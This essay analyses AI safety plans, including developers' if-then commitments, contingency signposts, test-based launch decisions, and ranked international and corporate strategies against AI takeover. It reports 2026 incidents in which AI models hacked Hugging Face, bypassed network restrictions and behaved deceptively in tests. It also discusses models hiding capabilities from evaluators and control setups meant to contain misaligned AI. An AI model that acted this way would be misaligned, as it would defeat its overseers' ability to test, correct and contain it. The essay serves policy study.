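Concentrating on one plan can still be the better choice if the work achieves little below some minimum size. Suppose a project has a 70% chance of success with at least 60 researchers but only a 5% chance with fewer. If a hundred researchers split evenly between two such projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%, compared with 70% if they all join the same one. Splitting would be better if each project instead had a 45% chance with 50 researchers and a 60% chance with 100, because the chance that at least one succeeds would then be about 70%.

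Alignment research may have such a minimum, since some of it, as Anthropic argues, needs a frontier model. A reader of *Have we already lost?* pointed out that companies also publish some of their findings late or not at all, so outsiders may spend months repeating work. The essay acknowledges that if the best hope is for Anthropic to win and then use its lead for safety, people had to concentrate at Anthropic.

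Some plans work only if everyone commits to them. A ban on large training runs does little if one powerful country stays out, and Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that even if all the big developers held back, this would only delay the danger unless progress in chips and algorithms also stopped. Some fallbacks would undermine such a ban. A government that secretly keeps a giant data centre ready in case others cheat gives the others a reason to do the same. Plans for dealing with a rogue AI and alignment research on existing models don't have this problem, so signing a ban is no reason to give them up.

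Opponents of hastening also present their plan as the only solution. An October 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum called a global stop "our only reasonable hope" in its title. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, by natezsharpe, raises the milder possibility that "the only rational path forward" is to hold off until people are far more confident in AGI's safety, which gives the pause a condition for ending. In The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky calls any result of his book short of an effective shutdown treaty a "sad little consolation prize". The Decoder takes him to mean that testing AI models and researching how they work is pointless.

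People who want a treaty could make the same mistake as people who hurry if they stopped funding alignment research. Suppose a treaty has a 20% chance of holding, and alignment research has a 25% chance of preventing disaster if it doesn't. Together they give a 40% chance of success. Dropping the research would cut that to 20%, unless dropping it made the treaty much more likely to hold. A pause has one advantage over hastening, because people can end it if it turns out to be a mistake, but they may not be able to undo the launch of a superintelligence.

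Karnofsky would rather have a playbook than a plan. He thinks a plan suits a goal like starting a company, which is certain to fail unless several specific things happen. He thinks AI risk is different because humanity has a fair chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety barely grows. In his view, people can raise that chance with a set of "plays" that each help even if the others go badly.

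Karnofsky recommends four measures. Alignment research might produce a method cheap enough for every developer to use, and even one convincing demonstration of an AI deceiving its makers would strengthen the case for regulation. Safety standards could begin as loose voluntary rules and later become the model for laws. A careful AI company could show others how to protect their models, or use a lead of several months for automated safety research. Better security could make stealing a powerful model take months, though Karnofsky doubts that security alone could save the situation if everything else went wrong.

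Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60%, and each of the four plays removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. Together they reduce it to 39%. If one of them achieves nothing, the other three still reduce it to 44%. If the four were instead steps in a plan that needed all of them to succeed, one failure would eliminate the entire reduction.

The plays can interfere with one another, however. A company that speeds up the race could easily undo what the other plays achieve. Karnofsky says helping an AI company is the play that could do the most harm, because such companies can do almost unlimited damage and outsiders can't be sure which leaders to trust. He also discloses that his wife is president and co-founder of Anthropic and owns significant shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

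Yudkowsky would reject the assumption that partial success counts. He thinks small improvements leave the risk almost unchanged until somebody can stop every dangerous project, because the next developer could still destroy the world. Karnofsky says he doesn't see why many pessimists are so confident. Even if they are right, two of Karnofsky's plays would be useful, because a pivotal act would require an aligned AGI and enough security to keep anyone else from stealing it.

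## What a contingency plan contains, and whether AI developers have one

A fallback helps only if people switch to it in time, and they are more likely to do so if they have decided beforehand what would make them switch. A contingency plan records those decisions. It has five parts:

- the assumptions on which the main plan rests
- signposts, which are observable events, named in advance, that show an assumption is failing
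- the action that each signpost triggers
- the time, money and equipment in reserve for that action
- the person or body that decides whether a signpost has appeared

A company that promises to stop if its AI becomes too dangerous has said only what it will do. Unless it also states which test result counts as too dangerous and who judges the result, its managers can continue for years without clearly breaking the promise.

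### Planning around assumptions

RAND, an American research institute, developed a general method for this kind of planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends, which is little help when the world changes suddenly. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method, in which planners instead start from an existing plan and ask what has to be true for it to work.

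Planners first list the assumptions whose failure would force a significant change of plan. They then look for plausible events that could break each one during the period the plan covers. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose shaping actions to make it more likely to hold, hedging actions to prepare for its failure, and signposts to watch for.

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the method with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost. Repairing an unreliable car is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. The most dangerous assumption may be one that nobody wrote down, for example that the guest likes seafood.

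To find hedging actions, planners imagine that one of their plan's assumptions has already failed and ask what they would wish they had done. This stops them from dismissing a failure because it seems unlikely. But finding a weak assumption helps only if someone acts on it. In late 2000, a manufacturer learned through RAND's method that it had assumed continued economic growth in its plans. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company finished doing so.

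Many AI safety plans, including the one by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, assume that dangerous abilities will appear gradually enough for tests to give some warning. The table shows how a developer might apply RAND's method to that assumption.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Why the assumption matters | Developers test for dangerous abilities every few months and add safeguards when a model comes close |
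| What could break it | A new training method, or AI that greatly speeds up AI research |
| Signpost | A model reaches a score that forecasters did not expect for another year |
| Shaping action | Increase the size of training runs in smaller steps |
| Hedging action | Build the next level of safeguards now, and practise stopping a training run |
| Who decides | A safety committee that does not answer to the managers launching the model |

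Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead, such as an enemy army's bluff. An AI developer has to consider whether a model has recognised a test and is hiding what it can do, because a low score would then not be reassuring.

A signpost also has to appear early enough to leave time for a response. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and scores rise by 5 points a month. Managers need one month to decide on a response, and engineers then need four to build the safeguards. Scores will rise 25 points in those five months, so the signpost can be no higher than 55. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the signpost has to drop to 30. A company that leaves it at 55 will reach the danger level in two and a half months with its safeguards less than half built, unless it stops training until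 they are finished.

### If-then commitments and the promise to stop

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, around such promises, which the announcement of the third version, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), calls "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model passed a threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. It promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so it would have had to stop if they weren't ready.

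People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on a promise of this kind, because it requires little of the company until the condition is met. But the promise then becomes hard to keep, because by that point the company has a powerful model and perhaps a rival close behind.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

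GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes an initially negative reaction to the change, but notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The company turned some stricter measures, including a demanding standard of protection against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing safety goals, on which it grades itself, and regular reports on the overall risk from its models. These give outsiders more information than before, but reporting a risk does not commit the company to act on it.

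The critic Nathan Calvin included the lost promise in a list of reasons to doubt the company. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Those sacrifices are evidence that the company will sometimes accept a loss, but people can't tell from them when it will do so again. The promise was meant to let people know that in advance.

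### What the developers promise now

Anthropic's policy names four kinds of dangerous AI: two that concern chemical and biological weapons, one that has wide access to sensitive systems and could sabotage them, and one that automates research, including research on AI itself. For each, the company describes what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its plans for automated research include recording and analysing all critical AI development work and running ambitious projects to protect its models, but they do not include an automatic stop.

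Whether Anthropic must delay a model that has passed the threshold for automated AI research depends mostly on its competitors.

| Competitors' position | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed to match or exceed their precautions |
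| One has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| One is close behind and careless | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three and describes what people who fear a race worry about most. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too. The first row may not apply often, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Even if it did, the promise would last only as long as the lead.

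Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way to cross it is for AI progress to become twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled, but the estimate is too uncertain to settle whether the threshold has been crossed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company activated part of the policy in November, just before its shares began trading.

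Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they want to proceed mainly because other companies' models are just as dangerous, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. The extra approvals make this excuse, the weakest kind, harder to use. But the company can rewrite the policy with its board's approval, and it has issued five versions in 2026. Some revisions made the policy stricter, such as one in April that gave the trust the power to demand an outside review.

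OpenAI has kept a clearer rule about stopping. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches a "High" threshold of dangerous ability to users until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold must also have such safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

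OpenAI's rule also has an exception for competition. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions make the exception narrower than Anthropic's, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met. Fortune (2025) reports that the exception drew criticism.

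Google DeepMind's plan also relies on other leading developers taking precautions. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

Together, these exceptions can keep any developer from stopping. Suppose two developers each promise to stop at a dangerous threshold, but only if the other does too. If each expects the other to continue, both will continue without breaking their promises. They need a way to show each other that they have stopped, or a government that can make both stop.

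### Letting test results decide the launch

A threshold tells a developer when to test and what to do about the result, but passing a test is only evidence of safety. Bostrom works out how much evidence it gives in a version of his launch model where nobody knows the transition risk. When AGI arrives, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. A system with catastrophe risk r passes a test with probability

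1 − r

so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five.

Suppose for simplicity that the risk stays the same between tests. The average risk before any test is 50%. One pass lowers it to about 20% and one failure raises it to about 80%. Three passes in a row lower it to 9%, mostly by ruling out the worst cases. A system with an 80% risk would pass all three only 0.8% of the time, while one with a 20% risk would do so 51% of the time. Three passes therefore favour 20% over 80% by

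(0.8 / 0.2)³ = 64 to 1

But three passes favour a 10% risk over a 20% risk by only (0.9 / 0.8)³, or about 1.4 to 1. A developer would need 36 passes in a row to tell those two apart as confidently as three passes separate 20% from 80%. Telling 1% from 5% would take 101. Under the survival rule described earlier, people who mainly want humanity to survive should launch at a transition risk of about 0.9% if other dangers pose a 0.1% yearly risk. A short series of tests like these could not show that a system was that safe.

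In Bostrom's full model, researchers keep improving the system and run a new test each time they have cut its risk by another fifth. Passing three tests then distinguishes good systems from bad ones less clearly, because a system that started out very dangerous becomes more likely to pass. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, rather than set a launch date in advance. Under this plan, developers usually launch within a year or two of AGI, or later if the system was very risky to begin with.

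All this assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than honest ones. If a dangerous system recognised tests and passed 95% of them, it would be about 1.7 times as likely to pass three in a row as an honest system with a 20% risk of failing each test. Bostrom also points out that testing has value only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision based on the results.

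### Trying again when a model fails

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a procedure for responding to signs that a model is misaligned. Developers train a model in the usual way, then look for misalignment with several largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings and putting it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training, change something and try again. Once a model passes, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it.

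Anthropic did this on a small scale with Claude 3.7. The company tested partly trained versions, found that they cheated on programming tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

Unusually, the proposal includes instructions for what to do if the whole method fails. If models keep failing in consistent ways, developers should "change plans" and explain as well as they can why alignment doesn't seem tractable. But the essay does not specify how many failures should trigger the change, what the new plan would be, or who would make the change. Developers could therefore keep trying the original method after each failure, and a company under pressure has strong incentives to do so.

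Repeated attempts have another danger, because each one may produce a misaligned model that passes anyway. Suppose that half of all attempts produce an aligned model, that aligned models always pass, and that 5% of misaligned ones pass too. The developer needs about two attempts on average, and the model that finally passes has about a 5% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in 20 produces an aligned model, the developer needs about ten attempts, and the chance that the passing model is misaligned rises to 49%. A long run of failures is therefore a reason to distrust the model that eventually passes, unless the developer learned enough from the failures to make later attempts much better.

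The essay suggests that developers with excellent versions of all the methods might be able to repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but that a handful of attempts could be too many if they had only two or three methods and bad luck. It also restricts the approach to systems at roughly human level, since a model much better than people at reasoning about safety might evade the checks in ways no human tester had imagined. For superintelligence, developers would need help from the aligned AI researchers they had already built, so that fallback depends on the first stage having worked.

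### How the plans held up in 2026

OpenAI's framework was the first to run into problems. After the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards success at tasks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company decided to rewrite the framework. Much of it dated from December 2023, and OpenAI considered it out of date for models that could hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

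A second incident followed on 20 September, when a model in training bypassed network restrictions and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control system that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. Under a rule from August, staff have 30 minutes to show that a security alert is false before they must halt the process. Nearly all the possible delay between an alert and a shutdown is therefore the time allowed for staff to check the alert.

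These precautions use computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% on top of what the monitored work uses, so with a fixed number of chips the company could do about 17% less of that work. A developer that has not set aside this capacity has to take it from research during an emergency, when managers are least willing to give it up.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and that the Wall Street Journal had described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published by OpenAI, confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee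 use, and another before public release.

Shelving a finished model after a bad test is much better evidence of a working plan than stopping after a breach. In September, OpenAI stopped training only after a model escaped its restrictions, but it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of a bad test. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short. It is still unknown whether OpenAI would accept a year's delay.

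In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says developers should have to write a structured safety document before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case requires developers to show that continuing is safe, whereas a threshold lets them continue until somebody finds a problem. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that nobody has studied before.

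METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows how weak a developer's argument for low risk can still be. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

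In RAND's terms, the models' limited ability was the load-bearing assumption, and Anthropic's own work was steadily undermining it. The company publishes its risk reports every three to six months. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of tasks that AI can handle grows about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. Anthropic also promises an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. This shortens the gap between analyses if the company notices the change, but METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

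Both companies have since proposed rules for slowing down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry but has not adopted that himself. Fourteen days gives testers time to find an obvious problem but is too short to retrain the model or build a new safeguard.

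On the same day, 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit, and that the first limit would concern whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. If every developer had to stop at the same point, a careful developer would lose less by stopping, and the exceptions for rivals would matter less.

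Such an agreement needs a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki, who had first suggested shared measures, admits that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

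Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Such training could make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its text prediction, so the model could become dangerous without reaching the limit. OpenAI's other tests would have to detect this, and developers would need to agree in advance to stop if any one of those tests gave a bad result.

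## Ranked plans for AI, from international agreement to open race

A company's contingency plan covers the failure of the company's own safeguards, but Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophes, asks what the world should do if alignment itself fails. In *Plan B in AI Safety approach*, he claims that nobody will solve superintelligence alignment before AGI exists. His reasons are that dangerous AI may appear by 2030, that a proof of safety would be too complex to rely on, and that the work would need a superintelligent safety team.

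He therefore wants people to develop fallbacks. Developers could limit AI's power by capping its abilities, allowing it only a few uses and keeping it inside several layers of containment. They could make AI easier to understand by building it to resemble a human mind, perhaps by training it on one real person's writings. Nuclear powers could agree to create an "AI nanny", a system that watches the whole world and stops anyone from building a dangerous AI. Turchin would also try to convince future AIs that people are worth more to them alive than as atoms. A commenter replied that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could turn those atoms into much better workers.

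The fallbacks need different amounts of cooperation. A company can contain its own AI by itself, but that doesn't restrain its rivals. An AI nanny would restrain them, but it requires an agreement between hostile governments and an AI that people can trust with enormous power. Turchin suggests using a human-like AI or an uploaded human mind as the nanny, but nobody knows how to build either safely.

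### Greenblatt's ranking by political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts plans by political will, meaning how hard governments and companies are trying to prevent an AI takeover. More political will gives safety researchers more time.

- Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff.
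- Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years.
- Under Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety.
- Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power and little support from managers.
- Under Plan E, almost nobody makes an effort, and the main task is to create political will.

Plans C and D leave too little time for people to solve alignment themselves. The aim is instead to make AIs trustworthy enough to take over the safety work, even if the handover is rushed and untidy.

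Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of a think tank, gives his figure for Plan D as about 45%. These are one person's judgements, since nobody has observed an AI takeover or a ten-year slowdown. Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress, but skill at predicting next year's models may not carry over to predicting a one-off catastrophe. By July 2026 he had raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19%, partly because the 7% assumed a nearly ideal version of the plan.

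He concludes that most effort should go to Plans C and D, because work on a plan helps only if the world follows it, and helps more if the plan leaves a lot of risk to remove. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that by 2026 he thought there was a 28% chance that the world would follow Plan D. Suppose the chance of Plan A is 10%, and a new safety technique removes a tenth of the remaining takeover risk. In worlds that follow Plan D, the technique lowers the overall risk by about 1.3 percentage points (0.28 × 0.45 × 0.1). In worlds that follow Plan A, it lowers the overall risk by 0.07 points using his original estimate of the risk under that plan, and by 0.19 points using his later one. Employees and managers of AI companies can do much of the work on C and D.

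Some of that work needs no new ideas. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris thinks about 40 known measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove most of the problem. He has become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies have the time or willingness to carry out.

The think tank's head objects that Greenblatt treats political will as fixed when people could try to change it. The same estimates partly support this objection. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.38 percentage points, or 0.26 with the later estimate. A technique would have to remove 2–3% of Plan D's risk to lower the overall risk as much. So the choice depends on whether a given person is more likely to find such a technique or to make an international deal one percentage point more likely. Somebody with access to a frontier model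 may be better placed to find the technique, and somebody who meets ministers may be better placed to help bring about a deal.

The essay's evidence that political will can grow comes mainly from the US Congress. By mid-2026, forty members had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and the number was doubling every five and a half months. At that rate it would reach half of Congress in about 15 months. But discussing a danger in public is far short of voting for a treaty, and the author counts only about three members who have gone much further than discussion. The author also admits to an interest in the matter, since the think tank does this kind of advocacy.

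### How Plan A would work

In July 2026, Greenblatt and five others turned Plan A into a year-by-year story in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint slowdown discussed earlier. In the story, the deal delays superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. The group offers the story as a recommendation, not a prediction.

The deal begins in 2029, when the United States proposes it and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and AI chip factories declare what they have bought and sold. Analysts from many countries compare the declarations, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites, so neither government has to rely on the other's word. For the first year, governments stop all new training. Companies may keep running existing models, but inspectors fit the data centres with devices that would reveal a hidden training run.

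Training resumes in 2030 under the capability ceiling, which both governments raise together. Private companies still build and sell the models, but they must publish nearly all their research so that rivals and outside auditors can check how a model came to behave as it does. Customers' use of the models stays private. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.

In 2035, AI matches top human experts in every field and the ceiling stops rising. Until then, the case for safety rests mainly on control, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. In Astral Codex Ten's description, the AIs run in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that smuggling out a model would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Nobody expects these precautions to contain a superintelligence,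 which is the reason for the pause. During the pause, expert-level AIs work on alignment, starting by making themselves reliable enough for people to trust their research.

The handover in 2040 concerns what Astral Codex Ten calls the sovereignty layer of government. Aligned AIs get the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to decide policy. If a president ordered a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI would refuse. Hamamoto's summary describes a broader handover, in which institutions and equipment pass to AIs until people could no longer shut the AIs down. Any mistake about alignment that survives until then is probably permanent. The AIs need not move on to superintelligence immediately, and Astral Codex Ten argues that if they asked to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should let them.

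### The alternatives, and what the letters mean

*AI 2040* also describes other plans more briefly. The table gives median estimates by Eli Lifland, one of its six authors, as reported in Hamamoto's summary. Lifland assumes that each plan starts in early 2029. The last column gives the range across five of the authors.

| Plan | What happens | From automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding takeover | Odds that the world follows it |
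|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified international slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | US regulation buys some time | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

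Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that A is much better than B, C or D.

Some letters have changed meaning since 2025. Greenblatt's Plan B was a US government effort to secure a lead of one to three years, while Plan B in *AI 2040* slows China with cyberattacks or physical force. A government could secure such a lead without either, for example by tightening export controls. Plan C still means using up a lead, but C+ now covers the version with regulation. A race in which safety gets less than 1% of resources counts as Plan E. Plan S, an indefinite shutdown of frontier development, had no letter of its own in the 2025 ranking.

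In the Plan B story, the president merges the main American laboratories into one project and refuses to let foreign inspectors in. China responds, and cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president must either hand control to AIs that nobody fully trusts or risk war. The authors also fear that a government would carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown it was meant to make possible.

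In the Plan C story, the leading company pauses just before it fully automates its research. Rivals catch up, and the companies persuade the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still stay ahead of China. The authors disagree about what happens next. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of a takeover at about 70%, and Greenblatt puts it at about 20%.

Under Plan D, safety researchers get roughly 200 person-years of work done, compared with a million under Plan A.

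The estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover vary much less for Plan A, the international deal (70% to 81%), than for Plan D, the race (10% from Kokotajlo to 55% from Greenblatt). So Kokotajlo thinks the deal would raise humanity's chances by at least 60 percentage points compared with the race, and Greenblatt thinks it would raise them by about 26.

They also disagree about which change of plan helps most. Lifland's figures rise by 15 points from D to C and by another 32 from C to A. Greenblatt's takeover risk falls from 45% to 20% between D and C, then hardly changes between C and A. His figures may not be strictly comparable, because the one for C concerns a particular scenario and the one for A covers a broader range of cases. If they are roughly right, persuading the leading company to spend a few months on safety would bring most of the benefit of an international treaty. Kokotajlo's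 view implies that Plan C is far from enough.

Under Plan S, which is not in the table, governments stop large training runs and ban research into better algorithms, but companies keep running the models they already have. The authors are sympathetic to this plan and think it might be better than Plan A. They still recommend A because less alignment research would have been done if the shutdown collapsed, perhaps within a decade.

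### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, divide the possibilities differently in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They sort them by who controls AI development and how countries treat one another.

| Scenario | What it needs | Nearest plan in *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | The technical means, laws and institutions to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, followed by a decision to stop | S, with Plan A's inspections |
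| US National Project | A government-led effort that wins the race, keeps its AI under control and then restrains everyone else | B |
| Light-Touch | Companies that avoid disaster with little regulation | D |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries that can see each other's projects and credibly threaten to disrupt them | B, with both sides doing it |

Barnett and Scher favour Off Switch and Halt and think the other three carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Their most useful idea is to separate building the switch from using it. Governments that disagree about whether AI is dangerous enough to stop could still register chips, train inspectors and pass the necessary laws. Plan A needs almost the same preparations for its first year. Once two governments have made these preparations, choosing between Plan A and a shutdown means deciding whether to raise the ceiling or leave it where it is.

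A light-touch world can turn into any of the other three while AI is weak enough for governments to control. A national project would make it easier for the US government to stop American development, because there would be only one project. But it would also give China more reason to fear American domination, so a joint halt might become harder. Mutual sabotage could bring both sides to negotiate once they see that neither can win. It could also start a war, and it gives each government a reason to hide data centres that inspectors would later have to find.

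### Which plans keep the others open

In a race, governments have every option at first but lose them quickly. In the Plan D story, AI automates coding in early 2030 and superintelligence exists a year later, so a government that waits for unmistakable evidence may have only months left to negotiate. Plan C adds a few months by using up a company's lead over its rivals. Once they catch up, the company is back in the race unless governments have used the time to reach some agreement.

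Trying Plan B first would make Plan A much harder to reach, because a Chinese government whose data centres the United States had just attacked would be unlikely to let American inspectors into the rest. A country can still turn to sabotage after a deal fails, which favours trying the deal first.

Plan A can turn into a shutdown at almost any time before the handover, because it begins with a year in which nobody trains anything new. Nate Soares of MIRI considers this its main attraction. In remarks that *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reproduces, he doubts that the plan would work as written, because people who rely on AIs to help solve alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks Plan S "has a shot," and that attempting Plan A might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S.

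An example with invented numbers shows what his argument depends on. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment succeeds during Plan A's pause, and a 50% chance that a shutdown would save humanity whenever it started. If alignment is failing, leaders notice and shut everything down in time with probability w. Plan A's chance of success is then

0.3 + 0.7 × w × 0.5

which beats an immediate shutdown only if w is above about 57%. Soares expects people to push on despite the warnings, so he has reason to prefer S from the start. Someone who trusts governments to stop, or who thinks that a shutdown would soon collapse, has reason to prefer A.

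Moving from Plan S back to Plan A is also possible, since governments could lift the ban gradually, but the ban might break down first. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed dismantling the supply of advanced chips, including the machines that make them. The reader estimated that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to revive a broken agreement. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else had advanced AI. The reader answered that chips wear out after about five years, and that countries that had destroyed their own factories would probably bomb a country that cheated.

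Another reader noticed that Plan S, as written, lets chip factories keep expanding. If so, a failed shutdown would lead to an even faster takeoff, and stopping chip production too would keep more options open.

Supporters of a long shutdown must also explain how the time would be used. One suggestion in the same discussion was to raise human intelligence so that wiser people could make the decision later. The author thought this would take at least 40 years to reach most of the population. The author also doubted that cleverer people would be less inclined to race, and many of the people now building frontier AI are already very clever.

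Plan A closes some options too, because nobody can withdraw an algorithm after publication. A reader argued that uncertainty about the right policy should favour plans people can amend later, and that full openness about research does not allow this. That seems right, though governments could begin the inspections and postpone the openness.

C+ may be the easiest way to get from today's race to Plan A. In the group's story, the deal comes in 2029, but in November the group forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that forecast is right, the deal would come about two years too late. In August the group had already suggested starting with American regulation and then extending it to other countries. Hamamoto lists the options, which include a temporary pause and a rule that companies may automate their AI research only with models at least nine months old. Another option would reserve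 about 70% of computing power for serving customers and 25% for safety work that outsiders can inspect, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that the leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research and development.

Greenblatt thinks even a partial version of Plan A would be worth having, because verification and strong transparency achieve a lot by themselves and a poor version of the deal can grow into a better one. If he is right, the plan depends less on every condition being met than the story suggests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs an AI safety organisation, first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, then decided that this mostly reflected how hard the problem is. Tyler John had the same first reaction and still wants more nimble plans.

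### Whether governments would agree

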